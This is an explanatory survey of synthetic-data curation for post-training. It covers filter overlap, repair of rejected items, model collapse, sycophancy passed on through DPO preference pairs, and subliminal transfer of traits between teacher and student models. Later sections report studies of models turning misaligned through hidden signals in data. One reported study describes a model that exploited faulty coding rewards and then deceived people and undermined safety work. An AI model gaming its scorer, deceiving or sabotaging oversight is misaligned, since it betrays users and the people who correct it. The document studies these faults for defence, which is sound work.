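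Their proof doesn't support their further claim that early rejection can't bias the quality of the items that remain, because it concerns the expected quality averaged over all attempts, including the stopped ones. Filtering should change the quality of the remaining items, since its purpose is to improve it, and could lower it if the rules mostly stopped good but unusual solutions. A rule that stops at the first wrong sum would also discard solutions in which the model later corrects its mistake, which may be useful examples for a reasoning model.

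### When a second filter helps

Suppose two filters each miss 20% of the bad items. If their misses are independent, only 4% of the bad items pass both. If they miss the same items, 20% pass both and the second filter adds nothing. For two filters with the same miss rate $m$, and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the share that passes both is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

With $m=0.2$ and $\rho=0.5$, this is 12%.

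Even unrelated filters are likely to have somewhat correlated misses, because some errors are harder for any filter to recognize. Suppose half the bad items are obvious and two filters both catch all of them, but each filter independently misses 40% of the subtle half. Each filter then misses 20% of the bad items overall, and 8% pass both. If the misses were independent across all bad items, only 4% would pass both.

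A second filter can also reject good items that the first one kept. If each filter independently rejects 10% of good items, the two together reject 19%. So if two filters miss the same bad items but reject different good ones, using both is worse than using either alone.

*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues on the CuratorKIT team, June 2026) measured the overlap between two filters. The team had three Qwen3 models write questions and answers about passages from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. For the faithfulness filter, an LLM judge checked whether the source passage supported the answer. For the reward filter, the judge scored the answer's general quality without seeing the passage. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter generator with two judges.

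| Result | 14B judge | 35B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failed only the faithfulness filter | 13.4% | 8.5% |
| Failed only the reward filter | 16.9% | 36.6% |
| Failed both | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 57.9% | 37.1% |

The researchers conclude that the filters reject largely different items, and only 28% of the rejected items failed both. But most items that failed the faithfulness filter also failed the reward filter: 68% with the 35B judge, and 72% and 77% for the other two generators. Overall, 17.8% of items failed both filters, compared with the 14.3% expected if the rejections were independent. The faithfulness filter was still useful, because 8.5% of all items failed it but passed the reward filter.

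To measure how many bad items both filters miss, which these rejection figures don't show, the researchers planted errors in about 20% of the items. With the two larger generators, the filters together caught 82% to 90% of the answers that contradicted the source, but only 28% to 42% of the items with faulty instructions. They may share this weakness because both focus mainly on the answer. A separate check of the instructions would probably help more than a third judge of the answer.

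### Repairing rejected items

A developer can also repair rejected items instead of discarding them. In the June 2026 study, the repair depended on the type of failure. If an answer was far from faithful, the generator first retried with a strict instruction to use only the passage. If it was nearly faithful, the generator first retried at different temperatures. When these attempts failed, it could write a new question. An answer that failed the reward filter got one rewrite to improve the quality the judge had scored lowest.

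With the 14B judge, repair increased the number of accepted items by 42%, from 14,047 to 19,940. About half of the answers that repair made faithful then failed the reward filter, so repaired items need to go through the remaining checks too.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared targeted repair with generating a new answer up to five times. For the largest generator, they report that targeted repair accepted 88.5% of items and rejected 89.3% of the planted errors, compared with 72.2% and 48.7% for retries. The figures for targeted repair can't all describe the same set, because rejecting 89.3% of the planted errors and the reported 29.3% of other items would leave about 59% of the data, not 88.5%. That 59% is close to the 57.9% that passed before repair, so they are probably comparing the rejection rate before repair with the rate after retries. It is unclear how many bad items the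 repair let back in.

Generating new answers until a judge accepts one raises the chance that a bad answer gets through. If a judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and the generator writes five bad answers, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk, as does a final check by a different judge.

### Better filters or a better generator

The same study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the different datasets and compared its answers with reference answers for 1,400 test instructions. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores.

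| Generator | No filter | Both filters | Filters and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.559 |

The generator's size mattered more than filtering. Unfiltered data from the 4-billion-parameter model produced a better student model than any data from the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Filtering raised the score by 0.016 for the smallest generator and by only 0.003 for the others, which the researchers say could plausibly be noise.

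Most of the students were trained on about 3,000 examples regardless of yield, so the experiment did not test whether the extra data from repair was useful. ROUGE-L also rewards shared wording more than correctness, and all the generators, judges and students were Qwen models. Still, the result fits the *OpenThoughts* experiments, where the choice of teacher mattered more than filtering its answers. A developer making SFT data who can afford a stronger generator should probably try that before adding another filter. In RL, a better generator can't replace a good check, because the check supplies the reward. In the Arctic-SWE comparison, stricter tests improved the student with the tasks unchanged.

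## Faults that pass from the models into the data

The filters described so far mostly judge one item at a time, so they can miss faults that appear only across the whole dataset, such as a lack of variety or a slight tendency spread over thousands of answers. The student model can inherit these faults even if every item passes inspection.

### Model collapse

The best-known fault of this kind is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text split into 64-token blocks, then had it write the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations became the training set for the next generation.

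When later generations of the model were trained on none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. (A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.) By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation's training set included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Discouraging the model from repeating itself did not help, and doubled the perplexity.

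Rare material disappears first. Suppose one kind of answer makes up a share $q$ of a model's output and each generation trains on $M$ samples. The chance that a sample contains none of it is $(1-q)^M$, or 37% for $q=0.001$ and $M=1{,}000$. The next model then can't learn it, and no later generation brings it back. If each model copies its training data perfectly, and $D_t$ is the probability that two random answers from generation $t$ differ, the average loss of variety is

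$$D_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)D_t$$

$D$ halves in about 69 generations with 100 samples, but takes about 69,000 with 100,000 samples, so random sampling alone would barely narrow the bulk of a normal training set. Much of the damage in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment probably came from generating text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and therefore leaves out unlikely text every time.

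### Keeping the old data

The experiment also discarded most or all of the earlier data, which developers rarely do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data with adding to it. They pre-trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each generation of models write a new dataset of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, test loss rose with each generation, and faster at a low sampling temperature. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

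A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates one number, such as an average, and an estimate from one dataset has an expected squared error of $E$. With replacement, every generation adds a fresh error to the previous estimate, so the total after $n$ generations is $nE$. With accumulation, the newest batch is only $1/n$ of the data and shifts the estimate by only $1/n$ of its own error. The total is then

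$$E\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)<1.65\,E$$

A developer could also replace the data but make each new dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been. The terms then shrink only as $1/n$, so their sum grows without limit.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

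The figures are multiples of $E$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression, and their language models behaved similarly. Enlarging the replaced dataset slowed their decline but did not stop it. The language experiment supports keeping a fixed original source, but it gives little evidence about whether people have to write that source, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories.

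A model can still get somewhat worse even when its error has a limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which accumulating data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own test on pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in test loss to a catastrophic increase. They note that the loss in Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which is collapse under only some of those definitions. They consider the catastrophic forms avoidable but take the disappearance of rare material seriously. Their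 argument concerns pre-training, and it isn't an independent assessment, because Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study.

### How good a selector must be

Filtering is the other proposed defence. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate the filter has to be in a simplified problem with two possible labels. Let $a$ be the share of correct labels that the selector accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones, as in the section on checkers. With unlimited data, the student becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

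$$e^*=\frac{1}{1+f/a}$$

and perfectly wrong if it is above. This is the same as requiring more than half of the kept labels to be correct. The weak interval tests, with $a=1$ and $f=0.25$, give $e^*=0.8$, so the generator would have to solve the task more than 20% of the time. For code the threshold is only a rough guide. Wrong programs differ from one another, so correct ones might prevail with less than half of the kept set, and a student with limited data will learn some bugs even when most examples are right.

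Feng and colleagues tested the rule on a small model that computes eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix. Its usual answer was correct 20.2% of the time. At least one of its 50 best candidates was correct 60.4% of the time, but taking the candidate it rated most probable gave only 19.2%. Students trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, while selecting the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. The break-even point was $e^*\approx 0.65$, low enough that a checker reaches it if it accepts every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones.

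A second experiment, on news summaries, had no such checker. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write the summaries and Llama-3, which summarized better, select those to which it assigned the highest probability. This worked about as well as random selection. Llama-2's own selection worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. A model that writes better summaries is therefore not necessarily better at selecting them, at least when it selects by probability instead of judging the summaries. The best selection method compared each generated summary with one written by a person. Training on the eighth of the generated summaries closest to the human ones worked better than training on all the human summaries, but this method requires human summaries.

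Repeating the process adds another risk, because the selector may be biased in the same direction each time. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this case in linear regression and finds that selection can help or harm, depending on the amount of data, the selector's bias and how strictly it selects.

### Which conditions real pipelines meet

Post-training pipelines mostly avoid the conditions that caused collapse in these experiments. Lambert associates collapse mainly with self-training on repetitive, unfiltered text from one model, and lists human data, varied teachers, deduplication and strong filters as the usual protections. Olmo 3's developers included real user requests among their prompts, took most of the answers from other developers' models, and filtered all the answers heavily. They also ran each stage once, whereas Shumailov and colleagues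 continued for nine generations.

The protection is less complete for variety. A single model wrote all the chosen answers in the preference pairs for Olmo 3's thinking model, so any narrowness in its style reaches every pair. Self-rewarding training comes closest to the dangerous case because it has no outside check. Most of the reassuring evidence is about average loss, which can stay level while unusual answers become rarer.

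### A habit that no preference pair shows

A varied and correct dataset can still pass on a bad habit. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models' habit of giving up a correct answer because the user objects. They put multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, to 49 models and kept 1,000 questions that every model answered correctly. They objected to each answer with 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

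The version of Olmo 3 7B that answers without written reasoning did this 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after RL. About half of its preference data consisted of delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen3-32B's answer was chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's, and GPT-4.1 had judged most of the rest. The rate was 35% after DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone and 21% after DPO on the judged pairs alone.

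Neither Qwen model is unusually sycophantic. The larger one gives in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%, but that makes the larger one more than 20 times as likely to do so. Blank and colleagues trace the effect to this ratio. If model $C$ writes all the chosen answers and model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$$

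where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give answer $y$. Putting this reward into the formula for the best model from the first section gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

So training raises the probability of whatever the chosen model does more often than the rejected one, even if both do it rarely. But the formula covers only the kinds of prompts in the data, so it doesn't explain why the habit carries over to conversations in which a user objects.

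Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on pairs from different Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows some of the results.

| Chosen model | Rejected model | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | None | – | – | 12.5% |
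| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

(The 38.1% comes from the study's appendix; the main text gives 35% for the same pair.) Larger models are often more sycophantic, so size could explain the correlation. The two OLMo 2 rows are evidence against this, since the smaller model gives in more often and the student's rate rose when that model wrote the chosen answers. The last two rows support it, since the student's rate doubled when the 14-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, even though that model gives in slightly less often than its partner. The ratio is therefore a good predictor but probably not the whole cause.

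Swapping the chosen and rejected answers cut the rate from 35% to 0.6%. The swap was a test of the explanation and would make a poor remedy, because it trains the student to prefer the worse answers. The student's MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it often failed to give a readable choice within the length limit.

Six other preference-training methods produced rates at least as high as DPO's. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate only to 21%, which is consistent with most of the effect coming from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

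### Why removing suspect pairs failed

Blank and colleagues looked for examples that could have taught the habit directly. Only 4% of the preference data had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and the assistant didn't abandon a correct answer in any of them.

Claude Sonnet 5 also rated how far each answer endorsed the user's stated or implied opinion. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. A reviewer reading the pairs would have concluded that they discourage sycophancy.

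Next, they used the model's internal activations to look for the responsible pairs. They measured how DPO changed the activations on the test questions, then removed the pairs whose two answers differed in a similar direction. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of a different bad habit. Here, removing up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs had little effect. They also ranked the delta-learning pairs by how well they matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. A student trained on the top 25,000 was less than 3 points more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

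The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Students trained on random delta-learning pairs gave in 14% of the time with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000. A developer could therefore discard more than 70% of the data and still get the original rate. Using only 10,000 pairs would avoid most of the increase, but it would also lose much of the benefit, because Blank and colleagues found that the habit grew at about the same pace as the preference learning.

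Using varied teachers worked better than filtering, but not reliably. Tülu 3 8B, whose preference pairs come from many models, gave in 11% of the time after SFT and 7% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues had the two Qwen3 models rewrite the answers to the same prompts, the rate after DPO was 27%. Olmo 3's judged pairs also came from many models, but training on them raised its rate from 12% to 21%.

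Blank and colleagues also suggest using teachers that are about equally sycophantic, but their results give some reason to doubt this advice. Llama 3.2 3B and 1B have nearly the same sycophancy rates (26% and 24%), yet a student trained to prefer the 3B model's answers reached 22%. The study tested only this one form of sycophancy, and all the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

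### Traits carried by unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) calls this subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who first reported it in 2025, told GPT-4.1 nano to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

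Harmful traits passed in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which also made it hostile or dishonest in unrelated conversations. They then trained a student model on number sequences generated by this teacher, excluding 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions.

The maths experiment is closer to a real pipeline. The teacher solved school maths problems, and the filter removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. Checking the final answers, as rejection sampling does, does not protect against this.

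A short calculation shows how such a transfer is possible. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let acquiring the trait move the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, this changes its outputs by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. A student that takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, measured by squared error, moves by $\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, with step size $\eta$. The overlap between the two movements is

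$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The student thus moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different $J$ and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Does a different base model prevent it?

In Cloud and colleagues' tests, traits passed only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B could not.

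Later studies agree that using a different base model greatly weakens the effect, but they differ on whether it always prevents it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters, instead of a preference. A Qwen model improved by 16.8 points after training on a more capable copy of itself's answers to unrelated instructions, but a Nemotron model trained the same way did not improve.

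With more data, a small effect appeared across model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model told to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the most systematic test. It uses small models whose starting parameters and pre-training data are public, and counts how many students developed a stronger preference than every control student. The gains in the table are increases in the probability of naming the teacher's animal.

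| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared start. The effect is usually small in that case, but the largest gain in the third row was 61 points, so a developer can't rule out strong transfer in a particular case. In the Pythia models, much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. Random sequences with the same number frequencies retained 40% to 92% of the effect in those models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

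Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation. They screened the student's text for the animal and related words, but the teacher's preference still passed to the student. A few hundred texts, each used several times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. When teacher and student were the same model, excluding animal names from the scoring sharply weakened the transfer but did not end it.

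Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all the parameters.

On this evidence, the safest choice for a developer is a teacher whose base model differs from the student's. Many pipelines use related models instead. Self-training and Constitutional AI use data from an earlier version of the student or a closely related model, and on-policy distillation often uses a teacher from the same family. A different base model also gives less protection when the training data is ordinary prose, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which natural-language text carried traits between model families. In the sycophancy study, a different base model gave no protection, and Qwen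 teachers changed an Olmo student.

### Misbehaviour learned from faulty rewards

In RL the fault can come from the scorer. False accepts and over-optimization make answers to the scored task worse, and the damage can spread to behaviour outside that task. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to exploit faulty rewards in coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. For example, it deceived people and undermined safety work, though nothing in the coding tasks had rewarded it for doing so.

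The researchers tried several safeguards. Preventing the exploits avoided the problem. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts helped only partly, because the model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. When the model was told during training that exploiting the scorer was acceptable, it kept exploiting the scorer, but the spread to other behaviour was greatly reduced, probably because the model no longer learned to associate the exploit with breaking rules. Developers had deliberately made this model more likely to discover exploits, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises in normal training.

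### Testing the trained model

Since reading the data can't reveal these traits, developers have to test the student's behaviour. This takes little work once they know what to look for. With 100 questions before DPO and 100 after, a rise from 12% to 32% would be about 3.5 times its standard error.

The choice of test matters more than the size of the test. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a specific wrong answer, such as telling the model that the answer was B. The SFT model gave in to these 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%. A developer who had used only these objections would have found a serious problem but concluded that DPO had no effect on it. In the Anthropic study, tests on chat prompts alone would have missed the misbehaviour that remained in agent tasks.

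Comparing a student with a control is more informative than looking at a single score. Cloud and colleagues trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait, which separates the teacher's influence from the effects of fine-tuning on numbers. In a real pipeline, this would mean training a second student on the same prompts with another teacher's answers, which takes a lot of compute at full scale. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that developers could use less compute by running the behavioural tests on candidate teachers before they generate any data. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where data and models come from. With those records, a developer would also know which teachers to test when a fault turns up later.
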